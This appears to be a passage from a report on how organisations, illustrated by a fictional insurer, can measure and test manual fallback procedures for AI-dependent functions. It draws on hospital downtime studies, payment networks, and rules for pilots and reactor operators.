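Many people first suspected that a shared cloud or network company had caused the overlapping outages. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were working normally, and Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no outages. A broad failure at one of these companies is therefore unlikely, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the three chatbots might share a dependency that no public status page covers.

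There is more evidence for a link between Grok and Claude. In May, Anthropic had agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to xAI's parent company, SpaceX. The two services began reporting trouble seven minutes apart, and xAI's apology shows that its outage affected at least one other company. However, Anthropic has not said that it was affected, and it also runs Claude on computers from other suppliers. It is plausible but unconfirmed that the problem in Memphis also caused Claude's.

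Users on X suggested that OpenAI then failed because people were switching to it from Claude and Grok. The timing is consistent with this, since OpenAI's problems began more than an hour after the others', but the company blamed a routing error and didn't mention a surge. Some reports also listed Google's Gemini as a fourth outage. Google never confirmed a general outage, although International Business Times found a narrower problem with newly created access keys listed on a status page for developers.

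If three services were each down 1% of the time and failed independently, all three would be down together for about 32 seconds a year. A 34-minute overlap in one morning would equal about 65 years of expected overlap. This is only a weak reason to doubt that such services fail independently, because people noticed that morning for being unusual and only some users lost access. Providers that share no equipment may also tend to fail at the same time, during American working hours, when demand is high and engineers are making changes.

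The insurer can learn something about its own plan without knowing what caused the failures. CircleID points out that separate failures in the same period can hurt an organization as much as a shared one if its fallback is to switch between a few outside providers. A claims team that moved from Claude to ChatGPT at 6:30 that morning would have had a little over an hour before ChatGPT also began to fail. After that, the team would have needed another working model or people who could settle the claims themselves.

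## Measuring the share of functions with a tested manual procedure

At the fictional insurer, 32 of the functions that depend on AI have a manual counterpart, meaning a way for people to achieve the function's purpose without AI, even if more slowly or in smaller volume. Of these, 24 have a written procedure, and 16 passed a live test in the last 12 months. The insurer could report either that 75% of these functions have a manual procedure or that 50% have a tested one. The lower figure is better evidence that it could cope. (Both leave out functions that people have never done by hand, which need a count of their own.)

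A procedure counts as tested when staff have followed it with all AI switched off and met the service floor. Managers must set the conditions and the pass mark before the test, or they can call any result a success. For claims, the pass mark would be the floor of 600 decisions a day, including its limits on errors and waiting times. The test should also run until all the work is done, so a team that decides 600 claims but leaves handwritten notes for someone else to type into the records hasn't finished.

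### Four levels of evidence

A written procedure shows that somebody has worked out the steps, but not that the steps work or that anyone has read them. In *A national study of in-hospital preparedness for Mass Casualty Incidents and disasters* (2025), 87 of 97 respondents reported that their hospital had a general contingency plan, but only 36 said that the hospital expected all employees to read it. Four hospitals in *Hospital preparedness for major incidents in Sweden* (2022) answered that all new employees should read the plan, but that this probably didn't happen.

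The document may also be outdated or unavailable when staff need it. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring*, guidance for companies that run AI agents, warns against emergency instructions that name retired systems or people who have left, and against storing the instructions in the system whose failure they cover. The insurer would make this second mistake if staff could find the claims procedure only through an AI search tool.

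In a talk-through, the people who would do the work go through the procedure around a table while someone introduces complications. They can discover that two steps don't fit together, or that one department expects something another can't supply. But the exercise doesn't show how quickly or accurately they would do the work. An assessor can say in three seconds that she would check the policy wording, but might need twenty minutes to do it.

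Staff can also test the procedure on past cases. The insurer gives them closed claims with the AI's summary, its proposed payment and the final outcome removed, and experienced assessors mark their decisions. This produces an error rate without risk to customers. The assessors should not assume the original decision was correct, because the AI may have made it. The test doesn't measure how well staff cope when customers telephone, documents are missing and the queue keeps growing.

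The highest level is live work at the planned volume, which for claims means 600 real decisions in a day. It tests people, procedure, software and workload together. A second group can check the decisions before any money goes out, provided that every correction counts as an error. A team that succeeds for one day may not be able to continue for a month. The insurer may also be unable to run all 16 functions by hand at once, even if each passes separately, because some may rely on the same people.

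The insurer's standard is stricter than some others. AWS, for example, describes five levels of maturity, with talk-throughs at the third and complete drills outside the live system at the fourth, so a company could reach the fourth level without doing any live work by hand.

### What hospital staff did when their records went down

Hospitals provide the best evidence on written procedures because they keep paper methods for when their electronic records are unavailable and sometimes have to use them. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a hospital without its records loses information but still has doctors who know how to treat patients. Hospital experience is therefore better evidence of whether staff follow a procedure than of whether they have lost a skill.

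The current US guidance is *Contingency Planning* (2025) from ONC, the federal health department's office for health information technology. It is one of eight SAFER Guides that hospitals use to assess the safety of their electronic records. It recommends that each patient care area keep enough paper forms for at least eight hours, and that hospitals train and test their staff. Hospitals should hold an unannounced drill at least once a year, review the written policy at least every two years and log all downtime tests. They also need a way to transfer what staff wrote on paper into the electronic record afterwards.

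Hospitals in a Medicare programme must confirm each year that they have reviewed the SAFER guides, although the 2016 versions still apply for that purpose, according to ONC's *SAFER Guides* (2025). With the 2025 guides, hospitals use a five-point scale to rate how much of the advice on each practice they have adopted. Sittig, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) suggest averaging the midpoints of these ratings to get an overall score, in *Revisions to the Safety Assurance Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience (SAFER)*.

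Such a score measures how much advice a hospital has adopted, and it can hide a missing test. The practice on staff training comes with seven suggestions, including a yearly drill. A hospital that followed the other six would have adopted 86% of the advice and could rate itself as having made "substantial progress" without ever holding a drill. *Bridging Global Frameworks and Local Practice* (2025) reports that six Kuwaiti public hospitals had, on average, "fully implemented" 68% of the practices for contingency planning, but this average could also hide missing tests. Staff may not even know that a procedure exists. In *End user experiences of an electronic health records platform* (2025), only 27% of the Kenyan hospital staff surveyed thought there were procedures for continuing care when the system was down.

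*Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) contains the most detailed comparison of procedure and practice. It describes a 300-bed hospital in the eastern United States that, after a ransomware attack in 2016, had no computer systems for about 48 hours and only some of them for another 48. The hospital complied with the relevant regulations and had its disaster plans on file. Its laboratory had held some drills, but its emergency department had never held a comprehensive one.

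Larsen and colleagues compared the laboratory's paper records with electronic records from the same period a year earlier. Across 15 types of test, the work took an average of 20 minutes longer, an increase of 62%. The true delays were probably longer, because the figure only covers the time until the machine finished its analysis. The procedure required staff to write down when they reported each result, but they rarely did. Staff described delays of several hours. The researchers also tried to use paper records from a second hospital in the same network, but none were complete enough.

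Interviews with 17 employees of the two hospitals helped explain the delays. Some staff remembered only half of a procedure and made up something "close enough" for the rest, which caused more trouble when the next shift took over. Nurses said they had received no formal downtime training and relied on senior colleagues who had worked with paper. Old versions of the procedures were still kept alongside the current ones. Doctors also kept ordering the usual range of tests from a laboratory that could normally process about 6,000 an hour, only 15% of which needed human intervention. The hospital could not have found enough people or space to do all of that by hand, so a workable procedure would have needed to specify which tests doctors should stop ordering.

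Healthcare IT News' *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says* describes a study of safety incidents that happened while electronic health records (EHRs) were down. In nearly half of the incidents, staff either had no downtime procedure or did not follow it. The study covered only 76 incident reports, and people file such reports when something has gone wrong, so its data can't be used to estimate how often procedures fail overall.

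Staff can also make dangerous mistakes while following a procedure. When a London teaching hospital unexpectedly lost its critical care computer system, staff moved all prescriptions to paper charts. *A review of prescribing & administration errors* (Mehta, Sloss and colleagues, 2019) compared the paper and electronic prescriptions of 47 patients and found 26 medication errors and one omitted allergy. Pharmacists had double-checked the charts, but not consistently. Checking only that every patient had a paper chart would have missed these errors.

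Asking staff whether they are ready doesn't show whether a manual procedure has been tested. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications*, surveyed staff at Severance Hospital in Seoul and received 93 replies. Of these, 67 said their department was always prepared to write prescriptions by hand, yet 59 had never written or carried out a manual prescription. Eleven thought they could always do so without looking anything up, 74 said they would need guidelines, and eight said it was impossible.

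### Tests that are too easy to pass

Managers may pick the testers who are most likely to succeed. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training*, describe a drill at a South Korean hospital in July 2024. Department heads named 60 people whose jobs an outage would affect. All 60 had taken part in the previous year's training, and they had two more sessions before the drill. This was reasonable for a trial of a new training platform, but the results can't show how a colleague on an ordinary shift would perform. The insurer should test whoever is on the rota that day, preferably without warning.

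In the same drill, staff took seven simulated patients from registration to payment and completed every case with no billing errors. But the hospital has about 3,500 outpatient visits a day, and seven patients are too few to create a queue. They are also too few to measure accuracy well. If staff make no mistakes in seven typical cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 35%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out an error rate above 1%, they would need to handle about 300 cases without a mistake. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that real crises would be harder and call the study a proof of concept.

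A live shutdown can also involve too little work to test a manual procedure. Severance Hospital planned a 90-minute shutdown of its main system for 2 a.m. on a Sunday, when it had few operations and emergency patients. It had 1,936 inpatients, but doctors issued only 22 prescriptions during the shutdown. The timing was sensible for maintenance, but the result is little evidence of how well manual procedures would work on a busy Monday morning.

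A procedure may also depend on data that would be missing in a real interruption. Just before the Severance shutdown, engineers copied the latest patient information from the main system into the emergency one, which they could not have done before a sudden failure. During a test at the insurer, assessors might work from a list that the AI had sorted by urgency that morning. By the second day of an outage there would be no new list, and if the insurer had switched the AI off because it distrusted the results, even the first list would be suspect. Testers should therefore start with the raw claims and sort them by hand.

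Finally, staff may use a different tool from the one the test is supposed to cover. Jo and colleagues replaced the hospital's paper prescriptions with an emergency ordering system inside Microsoft Teams, which helped patients but did not test whether staff could manage on paper. Staff may also find substitutes on their own. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (2026) cites South African clinicians who turned to Gmail and social media when their hospital's communication systems failed. An assessor under pressure could similarly turn to the chatbot on her phone. The insurer should block AI services on its network, turn off AI features in its ordinary software, place an observer in the room and ask staff afterwards what they used.

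### When a test expires and what to record

The insurer lets a test count for 12 months, which matches the yearly drill that ONC recommends. There is no strong evidence that a year is the right interval. ONC's guide grades its advice on training and testing as "required". Sittig and colleagues explain that this grade means a rule already requires something similar, not that researchers have compared different intervals. The insurer should choose a shorter period for work that staff forget quickly. Reviewing the procedure document does not extend the period.

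A material change should end it early. The insurer needs to define "material" in advance, because a manager who has just lost a pass will be tempted to call the change minor. It might use these rules:

- **Process:** a change to the policy wording, the payment rules or the software adds or alters a step. Staff may only need to retest that step if the rest of the work stays the same.
- **Staff:** more than a quarter of the people who took part in the test have left or changed jobs.
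- **Volume:** the service floor rises more than 10% above the volume that staff handled in the test.
- **AI:** the AI takes over another step, or a new version leaves its unfinished work in a different form or place. Staff would then have more to do by hand, or a different starting point.

The thresholds of a quarter and 10% are judgements that the insurer can adjust as it learns. The latest test result should always replace earlier ones. If a team passes in March and fails in June, the function no longer has a tested procedure, even though the March pass is less than a year old.

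Each test must leave a record that lets someone who was not there decide whether the test still counts. The example below uses invented figures for the insurer's emergency repairs function.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Date | 12 May 2026, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., without warning |
| People | The 11 staff on that day's rota, listed by name |
| Volume | 140 requests received and 120 repairs arranged, against a floor of 110 |
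| Error rate | 4 of 120 wrong, or 3.3%, against a limit of 5% |
| Tools allowed | Customer records, ordinary search, spreadsheets and telephones, with all AI blocked |
| Result | Passed, valid until 12 May 2027 unless a material change comes first |

Someone who isn't doing the work should keep this record. At the hospitals that Larsen and colleagues studied, busy staff left so much out of their records that the researchers couldn't measure the full delay. Records of failed tests should be equally complete, or the insurer will not know what to fix.

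To raise its share from 50% to 100% and keep it there, the insurer would have to write the eight missing procedures and then run at least 32 successful live tests a year, or about one every 11 days. It should also spread the tests out, because if all 16 current passes dated from the same month, they would expire in the same month.

### Weighting functions by harm

In the simple count, a function that arranges repairs for flooded homes matters no more than one that drafts routine letters. When the harm from losing different functions varies widely, and the board is deciding which to test next, the insurer should also calculate a weighted share:

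W = (w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each w is the weight of one function, and t is 1 if that function has a tested procedure and 0 if not. The insurer can base the weights on how soon and how badly customers would suffer, using the same scale of harm as for its service floors.

Suppose that losing any of eight functions would seriously harm customers within a day, so the insurer gives each of them a weight of 5 and each of the other 24 a weight of 1, for a total of 64. If the 16 tested functions include all eight urgent ones, the weighted share is 48/64, or 75%. If they include none, it is 16/64, or 25%. The unweighted share is 50% in both cases, although the insurer would be far less prepared to operate without AI in the second.

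The board should still see the unweighted count, because the weights are a matter of opinion. With a weight of 2 instead of 5, the same two cases would give 60% and 40%. Managers could improve the weighted figure by revising the weights, without testing anything. Anyone can check the count of 16 out of 32 against the test records. The weighted share can also be high when an urgent function has never been tested, so the board also needs the names of any such functions.

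## Counting functions that people have never done by hand

The fictional insurer has 60 critical functions, of which 20 use no AI and 40 depend on it. For eight of those 40, the insurer knows of no way for people to achieve the same purpose. Suppose one of the eight reads every customer message within seconds and alerts staff to anyone in danger, such as a family whose heating has failed in January. Nobody did this before the insurer used AI. Staff answered messages in order and found the urgent ones when they reached them, so they have no old procedure to revive or test.

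When the insurer reports the share of functions with a tested manual procedure, it has to decide whether the denominator should include functions that people have never done by hand. If it leaves them out, the board may not notice the functions that depend most on AI. If it includes them, they count as failures, even though some of them could never pass, however much the insurer tested.

### Four shares from the same 16 tests

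With its 16 tested functions, the insurer can report four different shares, depending on what it divides by.

| Functions included | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI-dependent functions with a written procedure | 16 of 24 | 67% |
| All critical functions, with the 20 that use no AI counted as passes | 36 of 60 | 60% |
| AI-dependent functions with a manual counterpart | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| All AI-dependent functions | 16 of 40 | 40% |

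The 67% figure is the easiest to dismiss because the insurer could raise it to 100% by throwing away the eight written procedures that have no valid test.

The case for 60% is stronger, because the 20 functions without AI would keep running if the AI disappeared. But they count as passes without being tested, and they make the score depend on how much of the business never used AI. With the same 16 passed tests and 100 such functions instead of 20, the insurer would score 83%.

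The choice between 50% and 40% is harder, and depends on why eight functions have no manual counterpart.

### Why a function may have no manual counterpart

People may once have done a function by hand but lost the means to do so. They may never have done it but be able to serve the same purpose in another way. Or the function may involve work so fast or so high in volume that people could not do a useful amount of it by any method. The history of card payments includes an example of each.

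In the early days of credit cards, a shop needed authorization for any purchase above a set amount, called the floor limit. Bank staff searched printed lists of customer accounts before approving the purchase, which could take an hour, according to Cryptosmith's *Pragmatic Security*, a summary of David Stearns's history of the Visa network. *Automating Authorization* reports that the network's first electronic authorization system went into production in April 1973. That system was ordinary software, not AI, but it presumably affected manual work in much the same way as AI does. A bank that wanted to return to manual authorization would need new printed lists and people who knew how to search them.

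In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) gives an invented example of how a firm could lose its fallback for AI today. The firm replaces its fixed-rule software for monitoring payments with a machine learning model, then retires the old software. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if it relies on a manual process that the firm has shut down or allowed to decay, regardless of what is in the firm's records. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that retraining people after the AI has failed would come too late for the first decisions.

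The early card networks also limited fraud without examining every purchase. They regularly sent merchants lists of bad card numbers and required authorization for purchases above the floor limit. Some fraud got past both checks. For example, dishonest merchants invented sales small enough to need no authorization. But the banks could tolerate the losses.

The insurer might do something similar for customers in danger. It could add an emergency option to its telephone menu and have two people search new messages for words such as "heating" and "hospital". This method would miss some customers the AI would have found, and the insurer would need to test whether it missed too many. If the method worked well enough in principle, the function would have a manual counterpart and would be counted with the other 32.

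Staff are more likely to think of such alternatives if the insurer records each function's purpose instead of the AI's method. For example, people may be able to "find customers in danger the same day" even though they cannot "score every message within seconds". The purpose should refer to the harm that made the function critical, because almost any activity would qualify under a purpose as broad as "keep customers satisfied".

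People have no comparable way to screen every card payment for fraud in real time. Visa (2019) reported that AI had analysed all of the more than 127 billion transactions Visa processed in a year, checking over 500 signs of risk in about a millisecond. The cardholder's bank then decided whether to approve each payment. Mastercard (2024) reported that the newer version of its own system took under 50 milliseconds. Visa's volume has since grown to 72 billion transactions in one quarter, or about 790 million a day, according to its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). If a person needed one minute to check a payment, Visa would need about 1.6 million people working eight-hour shifts without a break, and shoppers would still wait at least a minute at the till.

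Banks could check a small sample of payments by hand, or only the largest ones, but they would no longer be screening every payment. The wider service, card payments, might continue without full screening if banks accepted more fraud or set low spending limits. The insurer should therefore check whether the wider service could continue in another way before it concludes that a function has no substitute.

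### Aircraft that cannot fly without computers

Some machines are designed without a manual fallback, and engineers still consider them safe enough to use. The X-29, an American research aircraft, was very unstable because its wings swept forward. Its flight control system issued up to 40 corrective commands a second, according to NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft* (2021). Christian Gelzer, chief historian at the NASA centre that tested the aircraft, told CNN that it was "unflyable" without a digital flight computer. Engineers had concluded that if all three flight computers failed together, the aircraft would break up before the pilot could eject.

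The argument that the X-29 was safe to fly therefore depended on its computers being reliable. It had three digital computers, each with an analog backup. If one digital computer failed, the other two took over. If two failed, the system switched to the analog computers, and could keep working if one of those failed too. NASA estimated that total failure was as likely as mechanical failure in a conventional system. The two X-29s flew 422 research missions between 1984 and 1992.

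The X-29's computers did not use AI, but the aircraft shows that a function with no manual counterpart can still be safe. Requiring its pilots to pass a manual test would have been pointless. Its safety depended on how often each computer failed and whether one fault could disable them all.

An insurer would struggle to make the same case for its AI. Two AI services may share a host or a model, whereas the X-29's analog backups used a different technology from the computers they stood in for. The X-29 could also stay on the ground between flights of about an hour, while an insurer's customers need help every day. Most importantly, a standby AI protects against breakdowns, but it would go off too if the board stopped trusting the AI and switched all of it off. Good evidence about redundancy may justify running a function that has no manual counterpart, but it doesn't make the function reversible.

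### Excluding them, failing them or listing them separately

Leaving the eight functions out gives a share of 50%. This sets a target that staff can reach, since every function in the denominator has some manual method to test. It also keeps the measure focused only on the state of the manual procedures.

Excluding functions that have no manual counterpart rewards managers for declaring manual work impossible. If they reclassify eight untested functions this way, the denominator falls from 32 to 24 and the share counted as resumable without AI rises from 50% to 67%, although nobody has learned to do anything new.

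| | Before reclassification | After reclassification |
|---|---|---|
| Tested manual procedure | 16 | 16 |
| Manual counterpart, but no valid test | 16 | 8 |
| No manual counterpart | 8 | 16 |
| Tested share of functions with a counterpart | 50% | 67% |
| Tested share of all AI-dependent functions | 40% | 40% |

The eight functions without a written procedure would be the easiest to move, because the managers' claims could not be checked against a document. If they moved all 16 untested functions, the share would reach 100%. Neglect can raise the share even when the change is honest. If the last people who could do one untested function left, and the insurer then dropped it from the denominator, the share would rise to 16 of 31, or 52%. If staff found a way to help customers in danger without AI, that function would join the denominator, and the share would fall to 16 of 33, or 48%, until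 they had tested it.

Counting functions with no manual counterpart as failures avoids this, because the result is 40% both before and after the reclassification. *When Not to Automate* (2026), which proposes a scoring method for deciding which roles to automate, similarly counts the lack of a manual fallback against automating a loan-approval role. However, the insurer could then score at most 80%, even if staff tested everything that people could do. Managers under pressure to reach 100% might write a procedure that nobody could follow, such as one for screening a million photographs by hand. The figure also treats a function that can safely pause for three days the same as one whose loss would harm customers within hours.

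The insurer should therefore report the counts before any percentage: 16 functions tested, 16 with a counterpart but no valid test, and eight with no counterpart. These add up to 40, so a function that leaves one group must appear in another. If the board wants to track one percentage over time, 40% is the safer choice because reclassification doesn't change it. The 50% figure can appear beside it to show progress in testing.

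The eight functions that people have never done by hand also need to be listed by name, with a plan to suspend, simplify or replace each one when the AI is unavailable. Each plan should have an owner and a date by which staff will test it. Otherwise, the organization could put difficult functions on a separate list and leave them there indefinitely.

### A fixed list and a log of changes

The insurer should set its list of critical functions, and the group each belongs to, at the start of every reporting year. It can correct a mistake or add a function during the year, but it should then calculate the shares on both the old list and the new one. Otherwise the board can't tell how much of a change in the shares came from testing.

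Each reclassification needs an entry in a log. For the change in the table above, there would be eight entries, each with:

- the date, the function, and its old and new groups
- the reason and the evidence for it
- the name of the person who approved it, who should not be the manager whose results improve
- every reported share before and after the change

A manager's opinion is weak evidence that people can't do a function. The insurer could test this by giving experienced staff a day's real work, ordinary software and permission to change the method, then counting how much they finish. If they reach a tenth of the service floor, more people or a simpler process might make up the rest, but if they would need thousands of colleagues to reach it, the function probably has no human substitute.

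A function whose manual form has disappeared should still count as one with a manual counterpart but no valid test, because removing it from the denominator would hide the loss and improve the score. Shelby would treat it as "irreducible", meaning it has no workable fallback and stops when the AI does. That is right for planning what to do if the AI stopped tomorrow, because the insurer cannot rely on a method that nobody can use. The function should leave the denominator only when the board decides, on the record, not to rebuild the manual method.

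Some changes won't be logged unless someone looks for them. In another of Shelby's invented examples, a firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers and keeps a staffed contact centre that can take over. If the firm cuts the centre below the size needed to handle the calls, it loses the fallback without anyone reclassifying the function. The insurer should check its list at the end of the year and whenever it cuts a team, retires old software or updates its dependency map.

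### Functions that can safely stop

A function may need no manual work during an interruption if nobody suffers serious harm while it is stopped. Gan and Gan model how much human skill an organization needs when an automated checker fails. They note that the necessary reserve "can be small or zero" if the organization can safely delay the decision or suspend the service. Keeping a team trained for such a function could waste money.

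Critical functions can stop safely only for a limited time. If a function could stop forever without serious harm, the insurer should remove it from the list of 60 and log the change. For the others, the insurer has to state how long each can stop safely and compare that time with the length of the interruptions it plans for.

Suppose one of the eight functions compares the photographs in every new claim with millions of old ones to catch people who reuse a picture. Without it, the insurer could hold large claims for three days, if none was urgent, and pay smaller ones without the check. That plan would work if the AI were lost for three hours or three days. If the loss lasted 30 days or had no known end, honest customers with large claims would wait too long, so the insurer would need another plan.

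Suspending one function can also stop another. If the insurer held back every claim until the photograph check resumed, it would settle none and fall below its floor of 600 a day. If it paid every claim without the check, it might lose more to fraud. The plan must specify which claims wait, who may release them and how much extra fraud the insurer will accept.

An organization has options between normal work and a complete stop. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, people working without their usual checker detect 50% of errors if they wrongly flag 5% of good cases, and 78.9% if they wrongly flag 20%. These figures come from a model, not measurements, but they show how staff with limited skill could catch more suspicious claims by holding back more claims, though this would delay more honest customers.

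The organization should also test any plan to suspend a function. Staff should switch off the AI without warning, find the unfinished work, tell the affected customers and check that nothing is missed. They should then restart the function and measure how long it takes to clear the backlog. Passing this test doesn't count as having a tested manual procedure, because nobody has done the function by hand. The insurer can report the result separately as, for example, "suspension tested, safe for three days".

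### Simplifying or replacing a function

Since 1 July 2026, customers in Sweden have been able to buy food, medicine and fuel by card when shops lose their data connections, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). This simplified emergency arrangement deals with lost connections rather than the loss of AI, but an organization could simplify an AI-dependent function in a similar way.

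Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) describes how shops can take card payments offline. A card payment normally needs online authorization, but in an emergency the chip in the customer's card can authorize it if the customer uses the physical card and a PIN. The card networks were to allow at least 2,000 Swedish kronor per purchase, with the card issuer bearing the risk. The chip also limits the total a customer can spend offline before the next online authorization. On new cards, this limit is roughly the cost of a household's essential goods for a week. Shops must be able to store the transactions for up to seven days.

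The plan keeps the purchases people need most and lets many others stop. It doesn't work for contactless payments and generally doesn't cover cards issued to people under 18. Spending limits replace the usual check on each purchase, so the banks accept a limited loss.

None of this could have been arranged during an emergency. The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, began the work in autumn 2024 with banks, card networks, payment companies and retailers, who then had to change rules, cards and payment terminals. The insurer could prepare a simpler service that involves fewer outside organizations, perhaps by paying small, urgent claims up to a fixed limit without the photograph check. It would still have to agree on the limit and change its software beforehand.

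If the insurer can't suspend or simplify a function, it has to replace the AI. Ordinary software with fixed rules is the best replacement because it keeps working when all AI is off. Shelby suggests that a firm using AI to monitor payments might maintain a set of such rules. The rules will miss things that the AI would catch, so the insurer should run them on recent cases and update them as the work changes.

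Shelby also recommends designing software so that a firm can change AI providers. But a function that relies on a second provider still has no manual version, so the insurer should keep it in that group.

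## Rules on recent practice and retesting for pilots and reactor operators

The fictional insurer has a manual counterpart for 32 functions, but it also needs to know which staff are still in practice at them. For this it needs a recency rule, which requires a person to have done a task within a set period to remain qualified for it. It also needs requalification, the training and testing by which a person keeps or regains a qualification.

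US airlines and nuclear power plants have the most developed rules of this kind, and their staff spend much of their time supervising machines. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, estimate that airline pilots use automated systems 90% of the time, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight* (2016). An autopilot is usually ordinary software rather than AI, but it can deprive pilots of practice much as AI deprives claims assessors of it.

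### Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days

Under federal regulation 14 CFR 121.439, an airline may use a pilot in a required crew position only if that pilot has made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the preceding 90 days. The current text, in the eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, applies this requirement to the pilot as well as the airline. Landings in one type don't count towards another unless the FAA has designated the two as related and approved an exception.

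Pilots may do the takeoffs and landings in an approved simulator. A qualified person must occupy each crew position. The crew must operate the simulator as if on a normal flight, without the feature that instantly repositions the aircraft, so they can't jump from one landing to the next approach.

A pilot who misses the minimum must make three takeoffs and landings supervised by a check pilot. One takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine. One landing must follow an instrument approach down to the lowest limit the airline is approved to use, and one must end in a full stop. The check pilot may ask for more manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient. Regaining currency is therefore harder than maintaining it, which requires neither a simulated engine failure nor a check pilot. Having to regain it is also common. Flying's *Do airline crews have the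 same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes simulator landings as a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights, and many domestic pilots had to do them during the pandemic.

The rule doesn't mention the autopilot or require pilots to fly these landings by hand, so an automated landing could apparently count towards the three. Takeoffs normally involve some manual flying anyway, because the FAA bars pilots from using the autopilot below 500 feet after takeoff unless it has approved a lower height.

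Other US rules are worded more strictly. The eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications*, which covers many charter and commuter flights, requires the pilot to have been the "sole manipulator of the flight controls". The general rule for private and business pilots, reproduced by the business aviation association NBAA, uses the same phrase. The phrase clearly excludes a landing shared by two pilots, and less clearly one flown by the autopilot.

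Three ordinary landings show little about how a pilot would handle an emergency, so airline pilots also take separate proficiency checks. Under the standard schedule in 14 CFR 121.441, a captain must have passed a check in the past 12 months, and either passed another check or completed an approved simulator course in the past six months. Other pilots have longer intervals. The checks include takeoffs, landings and abnormal events, but the Inspector General's auditors found in 2016 that pilots could use varying levels of automation during them. A pilot who conducted checks for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of a mistake while being graded.

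### Shifts, tests and rare events at a nuclear plant

To keep a licence active under 10 CFR 55.53, a reactor operator at a power plant must do the job for at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter, according to the eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*. That is 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about 11% of a full-time job.

Reactor operators who fall short of the recent practice requirement must work at least 40 hours under the direction of a qualified operator, in the position to which they will return. Those hours must include a tour of the whole plant and all the required handovers between shifts. A representative of the plant must also certify that their other qualifications are current. Bainbridge pointed out that people taking over a process need to know its current state, and the tour and handovers address this need. An operator who has been away for six months may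 remember how to control the reactor but not know which pump is out of service.

The airline rule counts 90 days back from each flight, so a pilot who hasn't made a landing in that time can't fly. The reactor rule counts shifts by quarter, so an operator could in principle work seven shifts in the first week of January and seven more in the last week of June, and satisfy the rule for both quarters despite a gap of more than five months. An organization writing its own recency rule should therefore use a rolling period like the airlines'.

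Emergencies are rare, so ordinary shifts give reactor operators little practice in handling them. Under 10 CFR 55.59, operators must therefore complete one requalification programme after another, each lasting no more than two years. They must pass a written examination and an annual operating test, in which they demonstrate what they would do at the controls.

The standard programme also lists 27 exercises, which apply if they suit the plant's design. Operators do 12 of them every year, including shutting down the reactor and responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power. They do the other 15 every two years, including one on a malfunction in an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. Operators can use a simulator for anything they don't do at the plant. Several exercises specify manual control, which the pilots' landing rule does not.

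However, a completed list doesn't always mean the person did the task, because a senior operator gets credit for directing an exercise while someone else works the controls. A plant can also replace the standard list with a programme based on its own analysis of the job if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, approves it.

Plants must provide accelerated retraining to operators whose evaluations clearly show they need it. They must also keep each operator's examination papers and answers, test results and records of extra training until the operator's licence is renewed. An insurer could use similar records to check whether an assessor keeps making the same mistake.

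### Why nobody knew how often pilots flew by hand

In January 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities for manual flying, in training and on ordinary flights. According to Gan and Gan, the agency cited an increase in manual handling errors and argued that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. But this advice was a safety alert, so airlines did not have to follow it.

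Three years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew manually, so the agency couldn't tell whether its advice had worked. The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81, and only two had analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. Nobody had checked the FAA's estimate of 90% against data from the whole industry.

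Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, although its senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend on manual flying.

These findings come from a small sample and are now a decade old. A training rule with a 2019 deadline has since required airlines to teach and evaluate manually flown arrivals and departures, so pilots can no longer use the autopilot for every part of their checks. Airlines must also teach recovery from stalls and bounced landings. In 2016, the auditors were not satisfied with these requirements as an answer, because the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra exercises would be enough to maintain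 pilots' skills.

Asking pilots how much they practise may not fill the gap. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The researcher then tested them using only the basic instruments that would remain if the automation failed. The FAA's standard required a 4 on a five-point scale, but their average scores ranged from 3.2 for takeoffs to 2.4 for holding patterns, in which an aircraft circles while it waits. The insurer should therefore be cautious if an assessor says she still checks most claims herself.

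### Which flying skills fade

Flying by hand combines several skills, and some last longer than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined how prolonged use of automation affects these skills. Sixteen pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with three levels of automation. In the most demanding condition, they flew by hand from the basic instruments, without the display that normally guides their steering. The researchers recorded the percentage of tasks in which pilots made at least one significant error in speed, altitude or course, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

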